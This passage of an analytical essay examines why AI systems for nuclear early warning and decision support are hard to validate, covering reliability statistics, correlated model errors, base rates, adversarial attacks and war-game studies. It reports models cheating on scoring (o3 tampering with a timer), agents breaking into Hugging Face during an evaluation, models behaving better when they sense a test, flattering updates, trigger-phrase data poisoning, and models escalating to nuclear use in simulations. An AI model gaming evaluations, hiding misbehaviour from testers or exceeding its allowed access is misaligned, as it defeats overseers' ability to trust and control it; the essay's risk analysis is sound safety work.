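Aviation engineers have faced the same problem. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such software would run for ten billion hours between failures, on average. Waiting for one failure would take over a million years when testing one copy, or 114 years when testing 10,000 copies, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

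They then checked whether data from debugging could reduce the amount of testing needed. Programmers can record how fast the failure rate falls as they remove bugs, fit a curve and extrapolate it. In one program from an earlier experiment, the chance of failure per input was 98 per cent after the first repair and under 0.1 per cent after the sixth. According to the fitted curve, the program would meet the aviation target after 23 repairs. But the later bugs rarely cause failures, so finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

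Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by a different route. Suppose a program has run for a time t₀ without failing, and the observer had no earlier opinion of it. On their analysis, the probability that it runs for a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing, but only about one chance in 1,000 of running for another million. A good record for the method used to develop the program adds little confidence. If a method has succeeded in all n of its earlier projects, the probability that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is only 90 per cent after eight successes.

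Neither paper shows that ultra-reliable software is impossible. A program might already be that reliable, but its makers could not know until it had been in service for a very long time. Littlewood and Strigini preferred to design the rest of the system so that it doesn't need such reliable software. British guidelines for nuclear power, for example, did not let a safety analysis assume that critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant had to have other protection. A government could set a similar limit on the reliability that a safety analysis may assume for AI in NC3, which would be much easier to enforce than a limit on the probability of launch.

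### What faster computers changed

Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, a system that rarely makes decisions but that testers can test quickly. If a program makes one decision a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, their million years of testing falls to about 16 months.

Decision-support software could be such a system. Suppose, with invented figures, that a leader's staff use it ten times a year and that a wrong answer always leads to a launch. To keep the chance of such a launch below one in ten million per year, the software may fail at most once in 100 million uses. By the zero-failure rule, showing this takes 300 million tests without a failure. At a tenth of a second each, one computer could finish them in under a year.

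The number of tests is therefore no longer an obstacle in itself. In a short retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agreed that cheap computing had made very extensive simulated testing feasible, and denied ever setting a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. But they pointed out that other doubts then matter more, such as whether testers can trust the software that generates the inputs and whatever decides if an output is correct. The second doubt is severe for nuclear advice. No panel of experts could decide how to interpret 300 million imaginary crises correctly, so another program would have to supply the answers. The test would then measure how well the model agrees with that program, including where the program is wrong.

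Early warning benefits less from the exception, because it processes sensor data continuously. However, its developers can easily collect real data. *CUBICS* (2026), a paper on safety-relevant machine learning, describes running a component in "shadow mode", where it receives live inputs but its outputs have no effect on safety. A warning model could run this way beside the existing system. Five years without a false alarm would show, at 95 per cent confidence, that false alarms occur on average no more than about once every 20 months. That would be useful to know before anyone relies on the model, but it falls far short of showing a rate of one in ten million per year.

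In practice, industry does not demand complete proof. *CUBICS* notes that developers typically have full statistical evidence for at most some components and use qualitative reasoning for the rest of the safety argument. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, the international standard behind the safety integrity levels mentioned earlier, highly recommends statistical testing at the top level but also recognises that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate that way. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that some people were citing their work to defend certification without any such evidence, which was the opposite of what they had meant. If nobody can show that a system meets its requirement, the people who approve it should say so and treat the remaining risk as a political decision.

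### Testing the safeguards separately

The most important reply is that testers could test each safeguard separately instead of testing for the whole accident. An accidental launch requires several safeguards to fail, so they could estimate the probability that each one fails and multiply those probabilities, as in the event tree.

In the first version of that tree, the sensors, the operators and the leader fail one time in 1,000, 100 and 1,000 respectively. Showing this by the zero-failure rule takes about 3,000, 300 and 3,000 clean trials, plus a few years of operation to confirm that the model produces about 10 false alerts a year. That is some 6,300 trials in place of 30 million years. (The leader's share is unrealistic, since no president will sit through 3,000 exercises or react to an exercise as to a war. The other two are within reach.)

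But the separate trials don't show whether the safeguards fail together. Suppose testers show operators a random sample of false alerts, and the operators catch 99 per cent. In service, the operators will see only the alerts that got past the other sensors, which are likely to be the most convincing. The operators might catch half of them. To show directly that the safeguards fail together less than once in 100,000 false alerts, testers would need 300,000 joint trials, each with a human crew.

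Butler and Finelli calculated how much depends on the assumption that versions of a program fail independently. In their example, three versions run once a second and vote, and each fails once in a million runs. If the failures are independent, the probability that the majority is wrong in any hour is about one in 100 million. If they aren't, it could be anything from zero to about one in 100.

A long trial may not reveal whether versions fail independently. In another of their examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, the versions would fail together roughly once in ten billion hours, but a shared fault makes them do so once in ten million hours. Testers could run the system for 100 years, probably see no joint failure, and conclude that the versions were independent. They would then overestimate its reliability by a factor of several hundred.

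Experiments give good reason to expect separately written programs to share faults. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts that 27 programmers at two universities wrote versions of a "Launch Interceptor Program" without communicating, and each version was run on a million inputs. The average version failed on only seven in 10,000 inputs, but versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence predicts. Later analysis traced most of these shared failures to a few kinds of mistake.

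Versions can even fail together without sharing any mistake, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1 per cent of inputs are hard, and each version fails at random on a tenth of the hard inputs and never on the easy ones. Each version then fails one time in 1,000. If the failures were independent, two versions would fail together one time in a million. But both versions receive the same input, so when one faces a hard input, the other does too. They therefore fail together one time in 10,000, a hundred times as often as independence would imply. Littlewood and Strigini give this as a reason why separate development teams are not enough.

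Language models show the same pattern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with one third expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more. More accurate models also shared more errors, even across companies, so a government that bought the two best models available might get less independence than it expected.

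The finding holds for newer models. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 of them on ten benchmarks. They measured how differently two models write by how much a compression program gains from processing their texts together. Shared wrong answers beyond chance were still about half as common among the pairs that differed most as among the most similar pairs. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that 15 small models, asked to estimate quantities, tended to err on the same questions in the same direction, with a correlation of roughly 0.65 on the more robust measures. None of these tests involved missile warnings, where the correlation could be lower or higher, but the results make it a poor default to assume that models fail independently.

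Joint testing can still reveal a bad design, even though it cannot prove that a design is good. In the second version of the event tree, where operators and sensors depend on the same model, both safeguards fail on one false alert in 20. About 60 joint trials would almost certainly produce at least one such failure.

There is one design in which multiplying is easier to justify. Littlewood and the computer scientist John Rushby studied pairs of channels in which one is complex and the other is simple enough that it may contain no faults at all. If either channel can prevent the accident, the probability of an accident per demand is at most

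P(complex channel fails) × P(simple channel has any fault)

The two probabilities can be multiplied because the second is the probability that the simple channel is imperfect, and whether it is perfect is a fixed fact about the program that does not vary with the difficulty of the input. If the complex channel fails one time in 1,000 and engineers are 99 per cent sure that the simple one is perfect, the probability that both fail is at most one in 100,000. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes the calculation as pure arithmetic that any engineer can do.

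In a warning system, the simple channel might be a short program that blocks any alert unless radar and satellites both detect missiles. "Perfect" would mean only that the program follows this rule. The program would not stop the error described earlier, in which both sensors correctly detect conventional missiles and the model misinterprets them. A veto also increases the risk of missing a real attack, so the approach suits a reactor, which operators can safely shut down, better than a deterrent.

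### Prior evidence

Testers usually know something about a system before they test it, such as who built it, how they built it, and how similar systems have performed. A Bayesian analysis expresses this knowledge as a probability (the prior) and updates it with the test results. If the prior evidence is strong, testers need fewer tests.

The difficulty is that people can choose a prior that gives them the answer they want. Conservative Bayesian inference reduces the temptation. The assessor commits to only a few beliefs, and then uses the most pessimistic prior that fits them. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, describe a basic version in which the assessor has confidence θ that the failure probability is no higher than an engineering goal ε, which is stricter than the required limit b. The most pessimistic prior puts a good system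 exactly at ε and a bad one just above b. After n clean tests, confidence that the system meets the limit is at least

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n]

Suppose the highest acceptable failure rate is one in 1,000 and the goal is one in 10,000. An assessor who starts 90 per cent confident that the system meets the goal needs about 830 tests without a failure to become 95 per cent confident that it meets the limit. An assessor who starts at 50 per cent needs about 3,300, and one who starts at 10 per cent needs about 5,700. Good prior evidence can therefore save a lot of testing when the requirement is modest.

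When the requirement is extreme, good prior evidence shortens the test, but not enough to make it practical. Suppose the limit is a one-in-ten-million chance of failure per year and the goal is one in 100 million. Even an assessor who starts out 90 per cent confident needs more than eight million years without a failure to reach 95 per cent. A century without one would multiply the odds by only 1.000009, so the assessor in effect has to be convinced before the test begins. Littlewood and Strigini found the same in 1993. They calculated that an observer who saw 1,000 failure-free hours could accept that a system would more likely than not survive a million hours only if the observer had already given it almost an even chance of doing so.

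Such a strong belief could come from a mathematical proof for a small program, or from a long service record for a valve. A large neural network that interprets attacks has neither, and its developer's confidence is not a substitute.

Clean results can even lower confidence in a system. Salako and Zhao allow for the possibility that failures come in clusters, as they might if a vehicle drove into bad weather. A long clean run could then mean that the system is very reliable, or that it is unreliable in conditions that have not yet come up. If the assessor began with too little confidence in the system, more clean tests eventually make the second explanation seem more likely, and the assessor's confidence falls. In some cases a few scattered failures would justify more confidence than a clean run, because they would suggest that failures do not cluster. The same doubt applies to a nuclear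 warning system that has run for decades without incident.

### Simulating rare events

Testers can also make rare failures happen more often in simulation and then correct the estimate. In importance sampling, they concentrate on dangerous conditions and multiply the failure rate they find by how often those conditions occur in reality.

Suppose, with invented figures, that sunlight strikes high clouds at a misleading angle in one satellite reading out of 10,000, and that a model wrongly reports a missile in one out of 100 of those readings. It would then make this error once in a million readings. Testers who simulated the ordinary mix of readings would need 100 million to see about 100 errors, but only 10,000 if every reading had the misleading angle.

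To do this, testers have to know that this angle is dangerous, how often it occurs, and that no other condition matters as much. If the angle is ten times as common as they assume, their estimate is ten times too low. Before September 1983, testers of the Soviet satellites would first have had to think of the sunlight. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, note that such methods typically require detailed data or a validated simulator. Engineers can't validate a simulated nuclear attack the way they validate simulated traffic, because they have no real attacks to compare it with.

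Another method, splitting, breaks a rare event into a chain of less rare ones. Testers define a score for how close a run is to failure, estimate how often runs reach a first level, restart from the runs that did, and estimate how often those reach the next. If each of six steps has a probability of one in ten, the failure has a probability of one in a million, but testers might need only thousands of runs to estimate it. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies this idea to language models. The method assumes that failures give some warning, so that the score rises as a run approaches one. Littlewood and Strigini's objection to treating software like a bridge applies here too, because software can fail on one specific combination of inputs with no warning just before.

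Researchers also extrapolate from the worst results they have seen. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses about 1,000 queries to predict the worst case among 100,000, assuming that risk keeps growing along the same curve. The forecasts can be sensitive to the choice of queries. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports reliable forecasts for unseen queries, but the researchers split a single collection of 7,725 queries into one part for measuring and another for checking. The forecasts may not hold for an enemy's attack, which would not come from that collection.

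These methods are good at finding faults, and every fault they find is real evidence. A very low failure rate from a simulator is much weaker evidence, because it is only as accurate as the list of conditions and the frequencies assumed for them.

### What an alarm means when attacks are rare

Even a warning system with a low and well-measured error rate can be wrong almost every time it raises an alarm. Suppose, for illustration, that the probability of a nuclear attack on any given day is one in a million. A good warning system might detect 99 per cent of attacks and raise a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once every 27 years.

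Over a million days there would be about one attack, which the system would almost certainly detect, and about 100 false alarms. The probability that an alarm means a real attack is therefore

(0.000001 × 0.99) / (0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.999999 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.01

or about 1 per cent. An officer who heard that the system was right on 99.99 per cent of days might well believe the alarm, although it would be false 99 times in 100.

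Petrov's scepticism in 1983 fits this calculation, because he thought such an attack improbable and the satellites untested. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) reports that he received an official reprimand for not following protocol. It also mentions that US Patriot batteries shot down several friendly aircraft in 2003 with human operators in the loop. Base rates may have contributed to those shootdowns too, because friendly aircraft were common over Iraq and enemy missiles were rare.

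Overall accuracy doesn't show whether a warning system can detect an attack. A program that reported "no attack" every day would have been right every day so far, but it would miss a real attack. Salako and Muhammad recommend recording false positives and false negatives separately. They show that an assessor who has only the total number of failures can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when trying to be careful.

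If an AI model cut false alarms to one day in 100,000 without missing more attacks, an alarm would mean a real attack about 9 per cent of the time. Adding a second independent sensor would help far more. Two sensors with the original error rates would both raise a false alarm on one day in 100 million, so if both reported an attack, it would be real about 99 per cent of the time. However, requiring both to agree would double the share of missed attacks, from 1 to 2 per cent.

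If one AI model processes the data from both sensors, some of its mistakes will appear in both results. The gain then shrinks quickly:

| When one sensor gives a false alarm, how often the other does too | Probability that an attack is real if both report it |
|---|---|
| 0.01 per cent (independent) | 99 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 49 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 9 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 2 per cent |
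| Always | 1 per cent |

If the model repeats only one false alarm in 100 across both feeds, the president's near-certainty becomes a coin toss.

The result also depends on the assumed probability of attack, which nobody can measure. If leaders believe during a confrontation that the chance of an attack that day is one in 1,000, the original single alarm implies a 91 per cent chance that the attack is real, even though the sensor is no more accurate. A decision-support model that overstated the other side's hostility could therefore make a false alarm persuasive without changing the warning system.

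Testing could support some of these figures. About 300 clean trials would show that a sensor detects 99 per cent of simulated attacks, and 82 years without a false alarm would show that it gives one on fewer than one day in 10,000. But showing that two sensors give a joint false alarm on fewer than one day in 100 million would take over 800,000 years. A government cannot wait for a test to show whether two sensors are independent, so if it wants the protection of both, it has to keep their data, software and analysts separate.

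## Why a good test result may not hold in a crisis

The calculations in the previous section assume that tests resemble real use. Developers of self-driving cars can come close to this by testing them on ordinary roads, but no comparable test is possible for a model that recognises a nuclear attack or advises a leader during one. Nobody has ever recorded such an attack, an enemy would be trying to make the model fail, and the software might have changed since the test.

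### Training for a war that has never happened

Distribution shift is a difference between the data that developers use to train and test a model and the data it receives in use. Training strengthens the patterns that predict the right answers in the examples. Some of these patterns hold only in the collection the examples came from, such as the tint that one hospital's equipment gives to its slides. A test drawn from the same collection cannot show whether the model relies on these patterns or on ones that hold everywhere.

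Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) measured the effect in *WILDS*, a set of benchmarks based on real cases of distribution shift. One model was trained on satellite images from before 2013 to identify how people used land and buildings. Its accuracy was about 60 per cent on other images from those years, but on images from 2016 onwards it fell to 53 per cent on average and 32 per cent in its worst region. Another model, which looked for tumours in tissue slides, fell from 93 per cent in the hospitals in its training data to 70 per cent in a new one.

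These researchers could measure the loss because they had the later images. For a nuclear attack, developers can only train a model on one simulation and test it on another, and both simulations may share assumptions about how the enemy would begin. Sensors would also behave differently in a real war. The enemy might have jammed or destroyed some of them, and high-altitude nuclear explosions disturb radar and radio. Exercises use real people and equipment, but the participants may behave differently because they know that nobody will die.

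The software could flag any input unlike its training data and decline to interpret it. This works for a tumour detector, because a doctor can examine the slide instead. It is less reliable for detecting a nuclear attack, which would also be unlike anything the sensors had recorded. A strict filter might therefore reject a real attack, while a looser one would let through oddities like the sunlit clouds of 1983.

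### Inputs designed by an enemy

In 2013 researchers showed that changes to an image too small for a person to notice could make a classifier give a confident wrong answer. Such inputs are called adversarial examples. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model multiplies each of 50,000 pixel values by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, adds the results, and reports a missile if the total is high enough. Random noise that moves each pixel up or down by 0.01 mostly cancels out, typically changing the total by about 0.02. An attacker who knows the weights can choose the direction of each change so that they all push the total the same way, changing it by 5. That is over 200 times the change that testers would typically see if they tried only random noise.

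Avin and Amadae (2019), in *Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons*, noted that years of research had produced no robust solution to adversarial attacks, and there still isn't one. In RobustBench, a public ranking of defended image classifiers, an attacker can change each colour value in a small picture by about 3 per cent. In 2024 Bartoldson and colleagues set a record there with a model that had to recognise just ten kinds of thing, such as cats and trucks. It classified 94 per cent of untouched pictures correctly but only 74 per cent of attacked ones.

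Defences for language models have done worse. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined twelve published defences against malicious prompts. For most of them, the designers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded against most of them over 90 per cent of the time. The original tests had shown only that the defences stopped the attacks their designers tried.

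These laboratory results probably overstate the danger to an isolated early-warning model. An enemy would have to break into the network to edit a satellite's pixels. Without that access, it would have to use decoys, heat sources or jamming, and it wouldn't know the model's weights. The danger is greater for software that summarises reports, because an enemy can write text that an intelligence service will collect. Avin and Amadae also worried about peripheral systems, such as relay satellites and the simulators that planners use to test strategies. These get less security scrutiny than core nuclear systems and are more likely to use machine learning. Some also serve conventional forces, so an attacker might not realise that the target will see the intrusion as an attack on its nuclear forces.

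An enemy could also plant a fault before testing begins. Souly and colleagues (2025) added 250 malicious documents to the training data of language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Every model then produced gibberish when its prompt contained a certain trigger phrase. Ordinary tests would have missed the fault because they would not have included the phrase.

### Equal scores, different models

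Many different models can fit the same training data equally well. Which one developers get depends partly on chance, such as the random numbers that training starts from. D'Amour and colleagues (2020) called this problem underspecification.

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020), in *BERTs of a Feather Do Not Generalize Together*, trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in random choices made during training, and all scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on the standard test. But their accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 per cent on pairs in which the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". A model that makes this mistake would be a poor choice for summarising reports of an attack, because it could confuse the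 attacker with the target.

Something similar could happen in the earlier example, in which most simulated nuclear attacks opened with missiles hitting radar stations. Suppose that in every one of them, hundreds more missiles then flew towards silos. One model might learn to detect the strikes on radars and another the missiles approaching silos, and both would get a perfect score. Only a test that includes one sign without the other would distinguish them, and developers have to think of including it. Training several copies of a model and looking for inputs on which they disagree can help. Agreement proves little, however, because all the copies learned from the same simulations.

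### Changes after the test

An update can damage abilities that nobody meant to change. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked two versions of GPT-4 whether numbers were prime. The March version was right 84 per cent of the time and the June version 51 per cent, partly because the June version was less likely to work through the problem step by step.

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the update had made the model too agreeable. The results of the company's automated evaluations and user trials had looked good. A few expert testers had felt the behaviour was slightly off, but no formal test measured flattery. A model with this fault advising a president would find reasons for whatever the president already wanted to do.

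A government could freeze its model after testing, but enemy tactics and its own sensors would keep changing, so the model's inputs would become less like the data used to train and test it, a problem called distribution shift. Unchanged software can fail in new conditions, as it did on Ariane 5, a European rocket that broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight in 1996. Its engineers had reused navigation software that worked well on Ariane 4. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster, so one number became too large for the space the software had reserved for it. The backup computer ran the same software and failed in the same way.

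AI agents make these problems worse. An agent is a model that pursues a goal over many steps, using software tools and often keeping a memory. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which is meant to scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders. The Pentagon promised to test it rigorously. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examines how far such a promise can be relied on. It reviews 240 documented testing practices and identifies eight assumptions behind them, such as that the system stays the same after the test and that its parts behave the same together as they do alone. The paper argues that agents weaken all eight assumptions.

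One reason is that each step of an agent's work becomes the input to the next. If every step is right 99 per cent of the time and one mistake spoils the result, a chain of 20 steps is right only 82 per cent of the time. An agent may also choose its own sources and tools, and so end up in a configuration that nobody tested. If it keeps a memory, its behaviour can change from one week to the next even if nobody updates it.

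Richard and colleagues think testers can still support narrower claims, for example that an agent stays within a defined mission or that its answers vary by a known amount from run to run. They also want each test result to expire and more of the evidence to come from monitoring in service. This makes sense for software that commanders use every day, but in nuclear decision support, years of monitoring would mainly show how an agent behaves in peacetime.

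### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tested language models as leaders or advisers in fictional wars. In *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) ran a war game with five off-the-shelf models, which are now long out of date. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, in some cases as far as using nuclear weapons.

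In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) applied the same idea to newer models at King's College London. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played itself once. Both sides moved at the same time. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement.

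The models chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. Payne gave each action a value between −95 and 1,000, which the models could not see. The side whose action had the higher value generally gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a lead of five points won the game. The table shows how often each model reached Payne's four nuclear thresholds.

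| Model | Nuclear signalling (125 or more) | Tactical use (450 or more) | Threat of strategic strikes (850 or more) | Strategic nuclear war (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

News reports widely repeated that the models had gone nuclear in 95 per cent of games, but that figure has been used for both nuclear threats and nuclear use. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applies it to threats. In Payne's paper, at least one side made nuclear signals in every game, and both did in 95 per cent. The paper also reports that at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of games, or 20 out of 21 according to Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games*.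 This rate is higher than any single model's because a game counts if either player uses the weapons.

Even the second figure may be slightly too high. Payne counts every action worth 450 or more as tactical use, but the actions at 850 and 950 are threats against cities. Payne would apparently count a player that went straight to such a threat as having used a nuclear weapon, and he mentions three cases in which a side threatened strategic strikes before anyone had used a tactical weapon.

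The most important result for testing is the effect of deadlines. In games without one, GPT-5.2 rarely crossed the tactical threshold (17 per cent) and lost every game against the other two models. In games that ended after 12 to 20 turns, it crossed the threshold every time and won 75 per cent. Testers who had tried only the open-ended games would have called it the safest of the three. Its opponents made the same mistake. On the last turn of one game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2 had often failed to carry out its threats and predicted a conventional attack. GPT-5.2 launched multiple nuclear strikes. (Payne cautions that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so he can't fully separate their effects.)

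The outcome also depended on the opponent. In one scenario, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. When GPT-5.2 played Claude in the same scenario, the game escalated to a nuclear attack on a military base and ended after 19 turns. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time at low levels of escalation, but in the middle range, where nuclear weapons came into play, it went further than it had announced 70 per cent of the time.

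### What the war games can and cannot forecast

Payne's rules reward escalation. The models couldn't see the values, but after each turn they could see who was winning. Some of the instructions also encourage escalation. In one scenario, both players are told that "the side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate", and another requires all options to be considered when the alternative is national annihilation. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, which is less surprising given these rules and instructions. However, the instructions did not determine everything. In one game of the first-strike scenario, Claude noted that the intelligence was only moderately reliable and opened by pulling its forces back.

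The game's accident rule makes the results look worse. A nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of becoming one to three steps more severe, and could never become less severe. Both of GPT-5.2's strategic nuclear wars happened this way after it had chosen a less severe action, although some of the paper's footnotes describe them as its choice. The forum post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* questions how Payne designed and interpreted this rule. Accidents do happen in real crises, but a risk that the researcher adds to the game is not evidence of the model's judgement.

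League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, found that the objectives of AI players in a war game may matter more than the models behind them. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* describes a simulated border crisis between two nuclear-armed states in which the AI players set their own aims and wrote their own moves. The players found ways to avoid war, even after the analysts gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. Once that side had the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms, the game escalated to nuclear use. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and acknowledge that their results can't settle the question.

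Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame the training data. Books on nuclear strategy discuss threats and resolve much more than accepting defeat or ending a war. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and voice their doubts in private. A model trained on public text therefore learns mostly from the exaggeration. Panda and Reddie add that games between models provide evidence about models, but little about how human leaders would behave.

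Running more games would not remove a bias that every copy of a model shares. League and Dawson compare this to repeatedly weighing meat with the butcher's thumb on the scale, which gives a precise but wrong answer. Correcting the bias would require comparing the games with real decisions, but there is no record of leaders deciding what to do in a nuclear war between two states. Historical wars are an imperfect substitute because models may repeat what they have read about them. In a set of Napoleonic games that League and Dawson ran, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier.

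*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the largest study so far, uses simpler questions. It gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios, with different countries in the leading role, and collected about 380,000 multiple-choice answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time. When nuclear threats were also counted, the models' rates ranged from 8 to 23 per cent. The average was 31 per cent when the models advised North Korea and 10 per cent when they advised the United States. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in doctrine.

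GPT-5.2, which was tested in both studies, almost never recommended nuclear use in the multiple-choice questions but crossed the tactical threshold in every one of Payne's games with a deadline. Neither result is its "true" rate of choosing nuclear use. A government could cite the first study to justify approving the model or the second to justify rejecting it, so whoever writes the test can strongly influence the result.

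The answers were also unstable. Jensen and colleagues put each question to each model five times, with the options in random order, and all five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. On 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. A staff officer who asked only once would not see this variation. But consistency does not guarantee restraint, since Gemini was the most consistent model and also chose nuclear use most often.

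Multiple-choice answers leave out much of what an adviser does. When the researchers repeated a sample of questions with "none of the above" as an option, models rejected the listed answers in 14 of 24 responses about arms control and proposed conditional cooperation each time. The study also includes no human answers for comparison. An earlier experiment by Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a US–China crisis without nuclear options and found that the models could be more aggressive.

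None of these studies measures whether a model's advice changes what people decide, which is the most important danger in decision support. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) argues for experimental war games on this question. Researchers could give every team the same crisis and the same information, but give only some teams an AI adviser. The results would still depend on the scenario, but they would show how people make decisions with AI's help, which is how governments say they intend to use it.

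### Models that recognise a test

Language models can often tell a test from real use. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave the models 1,000 transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. Given one transcript of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would give the test the higher rating 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people and 50 per cent for guessing.

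Models can behave differently when they treat a situation as a test. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, varied how much a model's written reasoning treated the situation as an evaluation. The more it did so, the less often the model secretly broke its rules. Some good results may therefore show only how a model behaves when its situation looks like a test.

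A model could easily tell a nuclear exercise from a real crisis, because military staff normally label exercise messages and the day's news would show no sign of a crisis. Testers could remove the labels and invent matching news reports, but then realistic data about an imaginary attack would be circulating unlabelled. That would risk repeating the 1979 false alarm at NORAD, when data from a simulated attack appeared on warning screens as if it were real.

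Models also exploit the way testers score them. In June 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3 had tried to cheat in about 30 per cent of its runs on one set of research tasks. In one run, o3 was asked to make a program faster. Instead, it returned the correct answer that the scoring software had already computed and interfered with the timer. Richard and colleagues cite failures in OpenAI's and Anthropic's own evaluation programmes, which the companies disclosed in July 2026. In OpenAI's case, agents in a hacking evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR concluded in August 2026 that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the scorer worked.

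Suppose developers train a decision-support model on exercises and score it by how often commanders accept its proposals. The model could raise its score, while giving worse advice, by proposing what commanders already favour or leaving out caveats that would make them hesitate. A simple classifier that looks for missile exhaust has fewer ways to raise its score without becoming more accurate, which is one reason to prefer simple models in early warning.

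### Adversarial training and certified robustness

The most common defence against adversarial inputs is adversarial training, in which developers attack their own model and add the successful attacks to its training data. This helps the model resist similar attacks. The record 74 per cent on RobustBench came from a model trained this way.

A good test result is a less reliable guide when an opponent is looking for situations the tests did not cover. In 2022 researchers trained a program to exploit weaknesses in KataGo, an AI that plays the board game Go better than any human. The program beat KataGo in more than 97 per cent of games, although it lost to amateurs. KataGo's developers then added positions like those it had exploited to KataGo's training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) tested this and two other defences, and newly trained attackers still found ways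 to win. Defending a model of international crises is presumably harder, because a crisis lacks Go's fixed rules and neither side can see everything.

Randomised smoothing provides a guarantee against a whole class of attacks, including ones that nobody has tried. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter set out its standard form in 2019. Engineers make many copies of an input, add random noise to each, run the classifier on all of them and take the most common answer. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the classifier gives the leading answer A with probability at least pA and any other answer with probability at most pB, no change to the input smaller than

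R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

can alter the final answer. Here, Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels.

The formula comes from considering the worst possible classifier. If an attacker moves the input by a distance d, Φ⁻¹(pA) can fall and Φ⁻¹(pB) can rise by at most d/σ each. A remains the most likely answer as long as the original gap between the two values is more than 2d/σ, that is, when d is less than R.

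Suppose σ is 0.5 and the classifier says "no missile" for 99 per cent of the noisy copies and "missile" for 1 per cent. Then

R = 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33) ≈ 1.16

In an infrared image whose pixels run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the guarantee covers turning one pixel from black to white, a change of 1, but not turning two, a change of about 1.41. More computing would extend the guarantee only a little. Even if the system gave the same answer for all of 100,000 noisy copies of the image, engineers could guarantee that answer only for changes of up to about 1.9, with 99.9 per cent confidence.

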